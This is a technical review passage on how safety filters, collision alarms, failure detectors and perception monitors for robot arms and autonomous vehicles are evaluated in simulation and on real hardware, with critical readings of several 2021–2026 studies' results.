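Tabbara and colleagues considered the models too unreliable to label violations for training, so they trained their safety filters on distances from the simulator. One version receives the robot's state and the exact position of every object. The other receives two camera images, the robot's own joint or hand readings, and a written constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle".

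Both versions learn to estimate how safe the robot can remain from its current state. If h(s) is the safety margin in state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the value of a state is

V(s) = min( h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) )

The value is the worst margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A robot that is 5 cm outside the forbidden zone but needs 7 cm to stop has a value of −2 cm. The filter estimates this value for the planned action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, among those it judges safe, picks the one closest to the planned action.

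Tabbara and colleagues tested each filter on the same 50 scenes per task. The table shows results for a single filter trained to handle all the constraints. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Task | Filter's input | Success | Runs with a collision | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | No filter | 100% | 76% | – |
| Moving a block | True state | 60% | 46% | 9% |
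| Moving a block | Images | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| Wiping a table | No filter | 62% | 84% | – |
| Wiping a table | True state | 9% | 48% | 19% |
| Wiping a table | Images | 6% | 72% | 13% |

When the robot moved a block, the image-based filter allowed no more collisions than the true-state filter, but it intervened twice as often and the robot succeeded less often. In the wiping task, the image-based filter prevented far fewer collisions than the true-state filter. The gap was even wider when each object had a separate filter, with collisions in 18% of wiping runs using true-state filters and 58% using image-based filters. With only 50 scenes, differences of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

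In another task, the robot had to stack blocks in a given order. With three blocks, it followed the order in 82% of runs when the filter used the true state and 80% when the filter used images. With four blocks, it followed the order in 94% and 64% of runs, respectively, and the image-based filter overrode 69% of steps, compared with 33% for the true-state filter.

Even with exact positions, the filter allowed a collision in almost half of the runs for each task in the table, so much of the error comes from what the filter learned. Both versions also tended to make the robot jitter in front of an obstacle without getting any further, which helps to explain why it wiped so little.

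Tabbara and colleagues found one major failure that did come from the images. When the arm and an obstacle overlap in the main camera's view, the image does not show whether they are touching or one is behind the other. The wrist camera captures too little of the arm to resolve this. In the stacking task, the filter sometimes moved the arm partly out of the main camera's view, which left the filter with even less information.

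The two filters also differed in their training, so perception alone does not explain the difference between them. The true-state filter had 8 million training updates, each on 512 examples, while the image-based filter had 600,000, each on 64. The true-state filter also received the forbidden objects as a simple code, whereas the image-based filter had to connect their names to what the cameras showed. More training for the image-based filter might therefore narrow the gap.

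The simulator also paused until the filter had chosen an action. Choosing one from images took about 220 milliseconds, but the robot was supposed to act every 50 milliseconds. A faster version, which uses the filter's own safe action without comparing alternatives, takes about 43 milliseconds, but it reduced success with three blocks from 52% to 33%.

### Delayed and noisy readings

Researchers can also start with a monitor that reads exact positions and then degrade its inputs. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, did this with a simulated one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others. The car's controller repeatedly plans a short route by solving an optimization problem, with a constraint for each nearby car. The solution gives each constraint a multiplier λ, which measures how much easier the plan would become if the constraint were slightly looser. The alarm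 uses the sum

S = Σ 0.95ᵏ · λᵢₖ · Δb

over every car i and planning step k, where Δb is a fixed small loosening of the constraint. The sum is large when avoiding a collision is difficult, even if the other car is no closer than usual. In one set of paired scenes, a car cut in along exactly the same path each time. The signal stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was free and rose to about 14 when another car blocked it.

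Chahine and colleagues compared this "stress" alarm with 15 detectors based on predicted distance, time to collision and required braking. They set every threshold on 500 training scenarios, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of harmless ones, and kept the thresholds fixed for 2,000 new scenarios. With exact readings, the new scenarios included 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented after the scenario began. A warning counted as timely if it came at least a tenth of a second before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. The stress alarm gave timely warning of 69% of these collisions, compared with 47% for the 15 detectors together and 75% for the stress alarm and detectors combined.

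They then repeated the scenarios with delayed, noisy or missing readings.

| Readings | Preventable collisions | Only the stress alarm was timely | Only the distance-based detectors were timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 309 | 85 (27.5%) | 18 (5.8%) |
| Delayed by 50 ms | 578 | 147 (25.4%) | not reported |
| Delayed by 100 ms | 969 | 192 (19.8%) | 169 (17.4%) |
| Noisy | 289 | 74 (25.6%) | not reported |
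| 5% dropped | 334 | 88 (26.3%) | not reported |
| Noisy, 5% dropped and delayed by 100 ms | 1,066 | 181 (17.0%) | 308 (28.9%) |

Delay did much more damage than noise or dropped readings. At its normal speed of 3 metres per second, the car travels 30 cm in 100 milliseconds, half the distance the controller tries to keep from other cars. With all three faults, the distance-based detectors gave the only timely warning more often than the stress alarm did, the reverse of the result with exact readings. A team that chose between the two alarms using simulator state alone could therefore pick the one that works worse with its sensors.

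The number of collisions more than tripled because the faulty readings also affected the controller. Each row therefore covers a different set of collisions, and the table does not show how many of the original 309 would have gone undetected. Chahine and colleagues also do not report how many collisions neither alarm caught in time when the readings were faulty, or how often the frozen thresholds produced false alarms. Changes to the car, such as 25% less tyre friction, had little effect on the stress alarm's share, which stayed between 23.4% and 27.5%.

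*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) likewise found that the type of fault matters. It tested five filters on a simulated humanoid robot by adding noise to the distances they received or by delaying their information about obstacles. Collisions rose sharply with even low or moderate noise for PFM, a potential-field method that pushes the robot away from obstacles, but it had the fewest collisions of the five when information was delayed. A ranking based on one kind of fault may therefore not hold for another.

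### An alarm that needs a clean image

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested an alarm based on a driving model's explanations of its own plans. The model, Alpamayo R1, takes camera images and produces a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short reason for it. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, with the original images and with added noise, fog, or changes in brightness. The alarm goes off if the wording of the explanation changes. In one case, the model planned to keep its distance from the car ahead when given the original images, but with added noise its explanation was that nothing nearby needed attention.

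A case counted as unsafe if the planned path differed by more than 5 metres from the model's own plan on clean images. The formula appears to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, in which case an offset of about 60 cm at every point would be enough. Because this definition doesn't use the true positions of other cars, the test measures whether the alarm detects a change of plan, which may or may not lead to a collision.

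AUROC measures the alarm's performance as the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect alarm has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. In the table, noise is the standard deviation of the random values added to each pixel's brightness. The last column gives what the precision would be if the share of unsafe cases had stayed at 18.8%.

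| Noise | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Unsafe cases | Precision | Precision at 18.8% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.873 | 78.7% | 4.1% | 18.8% | 82% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.744 | 60.1% | 11.3% | 48.5% | 83% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.717 | 62.4% | 18.9% | 61.0% | 84% | 43% |
| 70 | 0.681 | 63.3% | 27.1% | 70.6% | 85% | 35% |

The alarm's precision stays high only because unsafe cases become much more common as noise increases, though Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite the high precision as a sign that the alarm is reliable when it goes off. The false-alarm rate rises from 4.1% to 27.1%, and the alarm misses more than a third of unsafe cases at the three higher noise levels.

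A car on the road could not use this alarm as tested, because the car would have no clean copy of a noisy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing the explanations for consecutive frames, or training a classifier to predict large changes in the path. A comparison between frames would have to distinguish a sensor fault from a real change on the road. It might also miss fog already present when the drive began, since the explanations could be wrong in the same way in each frame. Speed is another obstacle, because the model took 8–15 seconds per frame.

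### Filters that keep some ground truth

A paper may present a filter as ready for deployment even though its simulated tests supply information a real robot would have to estimate. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that protects the whole robot arm and any object it holds. On SafeLIBERO, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. AEGIS, the earlier filter they compared it with, normally asks a vision-language model which object is the obstacle. To avoid those queries, the team gave all the methods the correct labels. The simulation results therefore leave out any collisions that a wrong label would have caused. The team also ran its filter on a physical arm with real sensors.

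Wilkinson and colleagues also found a problem with the reference verdict. MuJoCo detects contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface, so it may record a contact between objects that are visibly apart. When the team checked the recorded collisions, 89% of those recorded without a filter were real, but only 41% of those recorded with their filter were. In the other cases, a camera-based monitor that correctly detected a gap would appear to have missed a violation.

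Other studies use exact information in different parts of the test:

- **Depth.** *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) estimates an obstacle's shape and position from rendered colour images and the simulator's depth image. The filter does not receive the exact position, but simulated depth normally lacks the gaps and errors of a real depth camera.
- **Task progress.** In the stacking task, Tabbara and colleagues let the simulator detect when a block was in place and tell the image-based filter which block came next. They suggest that a vision-language model could take over this job.
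- **Competing methods.** *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that uses only onboard observations against two that receive a person's exact position. This favours the competitors, so any advantage for the new filter is more convincing.

Exact information can also go out of date. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two filters on SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles added. One receives the obstacle's position from the simulator at the start of a run and never updates it. The other tracks every object from colour and depth images at each step. It identifies the robot's target object using the policy's attention (the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its actions) and treats everything else as an obstacle. The table gives collision rates averaged across the four groups of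 tasks.

| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Exact position, read once | 21% | 71% |
| Estimated positions, updated every step | 27% | 27% |

With stationary obstacles, the exact position gave slightly better results. Once the obstacles moved, the exact position was almost useless, while the filter with imperfect but current estimates worked as well as before. Park and colleagues used ground truth during development, when they ran four episodes with an exact filter to choose which attention weights to read. The finished filter does not need ground truth. Its perception and calculations take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

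### Separating perception error from its consequences

These studies differ in what they hold constant, which limits how far a change in the score can be attributed to the sensors.

| Study | What stays the same | What else changes besides the monitor's information |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, simulated vehicle | The recorded runs | Nothing |
| *Successful but Unsafe*, two collision definitions | The episodes | Nothing |
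| Tabbara and colleagues, vision-language models | The images and simulator labels | Nothing |
| Tabbara and colleagues, safety filters | The starting scenes | The filter's training and the robot's movements |
| Chahine and colleagues | The starting scenarios and alarm thresholds | The car's movements and the set of collisions |
| Priyadershi and Frtunikj | The recorded scenes | The planned path, which also defines what counts as unsafe |
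| Park and colleagues | The tasks and obstacles | Which objects the filter avoids, and the robot's movements |

Researchers could separate the two effects by running an experiment twice. In the first run, the controller would use exact readings, while the monitor would receive faulty ones and have no influence on the robot. For the car in *Dual Stress*, the same 309 collisions would occur in every condition, so the missed warnings would be directly comparable. The stress signal comes from the controller's calculation, so the monitor would need to repeat that calculation with the faulty readings. In the second run, both would receive the faulty readings, which would show how many more collisions occur.

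The first run alone would not be enough to judge a safety filter. If the true-state filter controlled the arm while the image-based filter only judged its actions, the arm might never leave the camera's view. The image-based filter sometimes moved the arm out of view itself, and those errors appear only when that filter is in control.

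## Experiments on physical robots

On a physical robot, the reference verdict has to come from another sensor or a person watching, and either can be wrong. Runs on real arms are also slow, and a typical result is based on 20 to 50 runs per condition.

### Overheating wax

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a robot arm on two kitchen hazards that an ordinary colour camera captures poorly. In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax passes 72 °C. Wax looks different as it melts, but a colour image does not show its temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not show whether the robot is currently breaking the safety rule. The second task has a prediction gap, where the observations show a violation once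 it happens but cannot be used to predict it reliably.

The reference labels came from an infrared camera on the wrist, which covers temperatures from 57 to 77 °C. A program labelled a frame unsafe when the average brightness of the wax exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 72 °C. A filter that receives infrared images therefore has the same signal that defines a violation, which accounts for some of its advantage.

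The team recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm, and used them to train world models, which predict how the latent state changes after each action. They trained each safety filter entirely on its model's predictions. If the filter rates the planned action as too risky, it hands control to a fallback policy that picks the safest action it can find. The planned action was always to leave the pan where it was, so only the filter could protect the wax. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but in only 3 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

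On average, the colour-only filter took over when the wax was at about 69 °C, still below the limit, so late intervention does not explain most of this failure. Instead, its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate because of errors in the world model's predictions. Kim and colleagues had each model predict 16 steps ahead on recorded runs and compared the predictions with the real outcomes. The colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating for about 17% of the safe outcomes, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one recording, the colour-only model predicted a violation even though the arm was raising the pan. When a model predicts the same danger whether the pan is lifted or left, the fallback policy has no basis for choosing to lift it. Both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe outcomes, so infrared did not help with the opposite error.

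In a simulated version of the task, a small vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc but looks burnt in the colour image only after it drives off. The filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. The filter with infrared drove it off in time. A filter that learns what counts as a violation from camera images can therefore learn to avoid the visible signs of a violation without stopping the violation itself.

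The 15% is the share of trials in which the arm lifted the pan, not exactly the share in which the wax stayed cool enough. A trial ended when the arm lifted the pan or when the filter's own classifier reported a violation. In the colour-only case that classifier had no temperature reading, so some of the other 17 trials may have ended before the wax overheated.

### How much an image reveals about safety

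Kim and colleagues wanted a test that would expose an estimation gap before anyone puts a filter on a robot. They used mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label without the observation, and H(Y | X) is its entropy given the observation. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a score between 0 (the observation gives no information about the label) and 1 (it determines the label). A classifier that ignores the image scores at most 0, even if its accuracy is high.

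Nobody can compute H(Y | X) directly for camera images, so the team trained a linear classifier on the world model's encoding of each image and measured how well its probabilities matched the labels. The table gives the results, along with two standard measures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe frames and the accuracy on unsafe frames, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task and sensor | Mutual-information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
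|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The colour camera removes only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, even though its accuracy is 87%. Balanced accuracy, which more engineers are familiar with, would also have shown that the 87% overstates how informative the camera is.

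The score is a lower bound on the information in the image, because a better classifier might extract more. A low score therefore does not prove that the information is missing. The wax scores also come from very little data. The team had 40 recordings for this test and kept four of them for the final evaluation.

### Training with infrared and working without it

A third world model received only colour images, but during training it had to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images from its latent state, which makes the infrared camera a privileged sensor. The table compares the three filters, with temperatures converted from the brightness of the infrared image.

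| Filter | Trials with a lift | Average temperature when the filter took over | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 3 of 20 | 69 °C | 6 °C |
| Colour and infrared cameras | 20 of 20 | 71 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Colour camera, trained with infrared | 20 of 20 | 67 °C | 4 °C |

Training with infrared raised the lift rate from 15% to 100% without adding any hardware to the robot. The filter still could not infer temperatures from colour images. The new model's mutual-information score was 0.15, slightly below that of the ordinary colour model, since no training method can add information to an image. A low score therefore showed that the sensor was missing information, but it did not predict which of the two colour-only filters would work.

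The F1 for predicted outcomes did improve, from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 with both cameras. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely, whatever the current temperature. That is enough when one action is always safe, but it would not be if the right action depended on the hidden quantity, for example if a sauce had to stay between two temperatures. The filter's timing also remained poor. On average, it took over at a temperature about 4 °C lower than the filter with infrared did, and that temperature varied much more, so a real cook would often get an underheated pan.

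### Spilling rice

In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and must not spill any rice. A colour camera is mounted on the wrist, and a touch sensor on one finger measures how the bottle presses against it. Kim and colleagues labelled a run as a violation when more than five spilled grains were visible in the colour image. Because the labels depend on what the colour image shows, the camera detects nearly every spill, which explains its score of 0.962 in the test above. But the image does not show whether the bottle is full until rice comes out.

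The filter checks plans of 16 actions proposed by a policy trained to tip the bottle. For each plan, the world model predicts the result and the highest probability of a spill along the way. If that probability is below a threshold, the arm carries out the first 8 actions and the policy plans again. Otherwise the arm stops.

The team first let the policy spill 50 full bottles without interference and recorded the probability of a spill that each model had predicted for the actions that caused it. The colour-only model had predicted a probability below 20% in more than half of the cases, while the model with touch had done so once. Over all recorded stretches, the two models had nearly identical F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991, but on the stretches where they disagreed, the touch model was right about 75% of the time.

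They then used the 50 spills to set each threshold by conformal prediction, with a target of letting through at most 12% of spills. Each threshold was therefore the sixth-lowest probability that the model had given to a real spill. For the colour-only model that was 0.02, so the arm had to stop even when the predicted chance of a spill was only about 2%. With the thresholds set, they tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

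| Sensors | Threshold | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, and 7 spills in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 27%. The filters differed in how many harmless pours they refused. Without touch, the filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike. It missed 14% of spills and refused 82% of harmless pours. These error rates add up to 96%. A monitor that cannot tell two situations apart has a minimum total of 100%, and chance could explain the gap. With touch, the total falls to 54%. The extra sensor reduced the total error, while calibration let the team trade one kind of error for the other.

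Stopping was also safe in this task and had few drawbacks, because an arm holding a bottle can freeze without doing harm. Freezing over a hot pan might be harmful.

### Matched scenes in simulation and on a real arm

In August 2026, Peng and colleagues tested whether ManiGuard's simulated results carry over to hardware. They chose one clutter task, in which the robot retrieves an object from crowded tableware, and a shortened cabinet task that ends once the drawer is open and its path is clear. For each task, they built one physical scene to match the simulated one. Three fine-tuned policies (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6) attempted both tasks in the original scene and in changed scenes, where either the target object looked different or the objects were in new places. The team ran each of the 12 combinations of policy, task and scene type 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm. A human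 operator scored the real runs.

Simulation predicted success well, but not violations. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. Both settings ranked the three policies in the same order of safe success every time.

The 0.88 is weaker evidence about safety than it appears. Only 4 of the 131 successful runs in simulation (about 3%) broke a rule, so simulated safe success is almost the same number as simulated success. On the real arm, 32 of 134 successful runs (24%) broke a rule, so relying on the simulation would have meant underestimating how often successful runs are unsafe.

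Adding up the runs of all three policies shows where the violations differ.

| Task and scene | Violations in simulation | Violations on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original scene | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed scenes | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet, original scene | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet, changed scenes | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In the original scenes, the total number of violations was similar in simulation and on the real robot, at 27 and 33 of 180 runs. In the changed scenes, the totals were 19 and 90. Individual policies differed between simulation and the real robot even in the original scenes. In the original cabinet scene, GR00T broke the rule in 12 simulated runs and 21 real ones, while π0 did so in 9 and 4. In the changed cabinet scenes, the order of the policies reversed, with π0.5, π0 and GR00T having 4, 6 and 9 violations in simulation and 19,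 14 and 4 on the arm. GR00T's low count on the arm may be partly because the robot did little, since it completed only 3 of those 30 runs.

Twelve combinations are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.09 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. The zeros in the clutter task do not fully explain the low measured correlation, because the correlation among the six cabinet combinations alone is 0.02.

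### Physics, scene and judge

Three things changed together when Peng and colleagues moved to the real arm, and each could account for part of the disagreement.

The first possible explanation is that the operator judged violations more strictly than the simulator. The simulator's clutter rule tolerates a tilt of up to 45 degrees, but an operator judging by eye may have recorded a violation when the arm shoved a bowl hard or left it leaning. Stricter judging is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the real clutter runs in the original scene had only 4 violations. It could still explain some of the jump to 53 if the changed scenes produced many borderline cases.

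Another possible cause is that the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, according to Peng and colleagues. A few centimetres less space between two glasses could make the arm knock one over. The policies also worked from real camera images instead of rendered ones, so recolouring an object may have caused more errors on the arm than in the simulator.

In ManiGuard's main simulated results, none of the 5,775 clutter runs across seven policies broke the rule, even for policies that touched the objects and failed the task. Real tableware did topple or fall on the physical arm, so the simulated objects may be too stable, the simulated layouts too roomy or the rule too lenient. Because the rule registered no violations in simulation, these results cannot be used to predict which policy will cause violations on a physical robot.

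Two additions to the experiment would separate these explanations. The operator could score videos of the simulated runs without seeing the automatic verdict, which would show how much the choice of judge affects the results. Markers on the real tableware would let a tracking system measure tilt and height, so both sets of runs could be scored with the same 45-degree rule. Any remaining disagreement would come from the scenes, the images or the physics. Without such checks, the comparison supports using simulation to pick the more capable policy for these two tasks, but not using simulated violation rates to estimate how often the robot will break a rule.

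### Failure detectors on real arms

Kim and colleagues built filters for one known hazard, whereas a failure detector should raise an alarm whenever a robot's task is going wrong. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use signals that the policy already produces, such as its neural network's activations, so they need no extra sensor.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, estimate how much of the task remains. They take successful demonstrations and label each moment with the fraction of the run still to come, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear formula then learns to read this fraction from the policy's activations. During a new run, the alarm score is

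score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − time elapsed / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. Because the policy already computes the activations, the calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

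Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the detector on 120 runs of a real arm, 20 for each of six tasks. Half of the runs were failures. In each failed run, they marked by hand when the failure began and counted every later moment as failed. An alarm raised after the failure has happened therefore still counts as correct, so the test measures how well the detector recognizes a failure, which is easier than warning of one in advance.

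Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the detector told failed moments from normal ones on a real arm. The AUROC was 0.92 for carrying an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where guessing would give 0.5. They suggest that spilled beans fill so little of the image that the activations barely change. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but 0.26 means the detector's score was usually lower after a spill than at normal moments. The robot may have kept pouring on schedule while the beans missed the bowl. When they trained the detector only on other tasks, the AUROC for coffee beans rose to 0.84. Such a large change, with only ten failures per task, is a reason to be cautious about any single figure.

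The same study ran several older detectors in simulation and on the arm. One is SAFE (*SAFE*, 2025), which learns from both successful and failed runs. Two others are versions of FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual an image or activation is compared with successful runs. The last two columns differ because the reported averages are not plain means of the six task results.

| Detector | Simulation | Real arm, reported average | Real arm, plain mean of six tasks |
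|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SAFE, simplest version | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| FAIL-Detect on images | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The image-based detector did well in simulation but no better than guessing on the robot arm. The tasks also differed between the two settings, so the drop does not measure the effect of real cameras alone. A team choosing a detector from the simulation results would have ranked the progress probe last, although it ranked first or second on hardware, depending on how the results are averaged.

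The study gives alarm times only for simulation. When the threshold was set so that 5% of successful runs raised an alarm, the progress probe caught 19% of failures by the halfway point of the run and 64% by the end, and its first alarm came on average 60% of the way through a failed run. The more elaborate version of *SAFE*, which also uses earlier moments of the run, caught 72% of failures and raised its first alarm on average 53% of the way through.

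*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signs of trouble, activations far from anything in the policy's training data and a policy that keeps changing its plan. Many policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps in time with the start of the new one. On a successful run, the two usually agree. The detector measures the difference between them relative to the arm's speed and smooths it over time, because a single change of plan is often harmless. It raises an alarm if either sign exceeds its threshold.

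The team tested the detector on six tasks with real robot arms, using two policies and roughly 80 runs per policy. They scored it against one label per run, success or failure. They did not mark when a failure began, because the robots could retry a failed step and any start time would be arbitrary. The detector's average precision over all thresholds ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, depending on the task and policy. The sign based on activations tended to appear earlier, while the one based on changing plans was usually more accurate.

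It is hard to judge from these summary scores whether an alarm would come in time to stop a robot. The scores cover every possible threshold, so they do not correspond to one false-alarm rate. They also depend on how often the policy fails, because precision does. The timing score has the same problem. It adds up detection times over the range of precision from the failure rate to 1, so if 80% of runs fail, it cannot exceed 0.2 even for a detector that never gives a useful alarm. A score of 0.1 on one of the tasks therefore does not mean that the alarm came a tenth of the way through the run.

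Seligmann and colleagues also say their detector can miss some failures, such as when a robot confidently stops halfway or ignores its instructions, because the robot's activations look familiar and its plans are consistent. They warn against relying on the detector alone around people.

All of these detectors need labelled runs to set a threshold, and physical runs are expensive. *SAFECAST* (2026) reduces the cost by training a detector on labelled simulator runs, with added variations in the images and instructions, and using physical runs on the target robot only to calibrate the alarm threshold. This detector outperformed a more expensive one trained on real-world runs.

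## Monitors that check whether perception is working

A monitor can check a safety rule directly only if the rule can be stated in terms of its sensor readings. For a factory robot that must not hit anyone, a laser scanner may be enough, because the monitor can compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the robot's braking distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with emergency braking in a car, where stopping for every detected object would be far too cautious. The car has to tell pedestrians from other vehicles, which takes a neural network that may be wrong. Many monitors therefore check the car's perception system, the software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. They raise an alarm when that description seems unreliable, whether or not the car is about to break a rule.

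### Checks on inputs, networks and outputs

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts perception monitors by whether they observe a network's input, its internal activity or its output.

Input monitors check for images unlike those in the perception network's training data. Asad and colleagues, for example, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to rebuild familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

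Henzinger and colleagues monitor a network's internal activity by recording the lowest and highest value each neuron in a hidden layer reaches on the training images. If a neuron stayed between 0.1 and 2.3 on those images but reaches 3.0 on the road, the monitor raises an alarm.

Output monitors can check a detector's outputs against temporal rules without access to the true state. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) mentions a rule that if a detector classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still classify it as one with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4 in consecutive frames would break this rule.

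A car with several sensors can also compare their readings. If the camera detects three obstacles in an area and the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions) detects four there, at least one of the sensors is wrong.

Each kind of check misses some errors. A network may interpret an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend scoring monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch rather than how many unfamiliar images they flag. Rules about consistency over time can't catch a detector that is consistently wrong, such as one that misses a pedestrian in every frame. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. The evidence is also limited, since half of the 16 methods in their overview were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain handwritten digits and tiny photographs.

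### Finding the faulty module

When two sensors disagree, the monitor has to determine which one is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a method for finding faulty processors in multiprocessor computers. It represents the perception modules as a diagnostic graph, where a line between two modules is a test of whether their outputs agree. The monitor then looks for the smallest set of faulty modules that would explain the test results. A module counts as faulty if its output is wrong, even if its software ran as designed.

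In the example below, one pedestrian is standing in front of a car. Three modules, one each for the camera, lidar and radar, count the obstacles in an area that all three sensors cover. Each test compares two of the counts and passes if they match.

| What happens | Counts (camera, lidar, radar) | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 1, 1, 1 | pass | pass | pass | No fault |
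| The camera misses the pedestrian | 0, 1, 1 | fail | fail | pass | Camera is faulty |
| The camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian | 0, 0, 1 | pass | fail | fail | Radar is faulty |
| The camera misses the pedestrian and the lidar adds a ghost | 0, 2, 1 | fail | fail | fail | Two modules are faulty, but any two would fit |
| All three miss the pedestrian | 0, 0, 0 | pass | pass | pass | No fault |

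The monitor correctly identifies any single fault. If the camera and the lidar fail in the same way, it reaches the wrong conclusion, and a car that trusted it would ignore the only sensor that detected the pedestrian. The three tests would give the same results if the road were empty and the radar had reported an object that wasn't there, so no analysis of them could distinguish the two cases.

If a monitor is to identify every combination of up to k faults among n modules, the theorem that Antonante and colleagues use requires that

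k ≤ (n − 1) / 2

Three or four modules therefore allow at most one fault, and at least five modules are needed to allow two. Each module must also take part in at least k tests, and the tests must be spread widely enough across the modules.

Comparing outputs over time adds tests. In a 2021 simulation, the team corrupted a car's GPS readings for a fraction of a second, which also made the car's combined position estimate wrong. The monitor always detected a fault. It never identified both faulty modules from a single moment's outputs, but it identified both in 46% of cases when it used two consecutive moments. Two simultaneous faults were more than the theorem allowed for that system.

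The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. In their 2022 study of a larger system, the monitor can identify up to five faults if a test always fails when any output it compares is wrong. That number drops to three if a test may pass when everything it compares is wrong, and to zero if a test may pass whenever anything is wrong. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, but the study can only estimate how many mistakes the monitor is likely to make with them.

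### Early tests in a driving simulator

Both studies used Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. In 2021, the team recreated a crash in which a car on autopilot hit an overturned truck. The truck was present in 20 of the 40 runs, and in 14 of those 20, Apollo failed to detect it and crashed. The monitor's alarms came, on average, about four seconds before impact.

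The study reports that 91.5% to 100% of cases were "correct critical", depending on the conditions, and concludes that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents. But in every row of its results, this percentage and the percentage of false critical alarms add up to exactly 100. The figures therefore seem to be shares of alarms. If so, they measure precision and don't show how many collisions the monitor missed.

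The 2022 study compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and sensor-fusion modules in ten kinds of difficult scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Each of the six pairs of modules was tested for missed or ghost obstacles, positions more than 2.5 metres apart, and conflicting obstacle labels. The labels for training and scoring came from the simulator's true obstacle positions.

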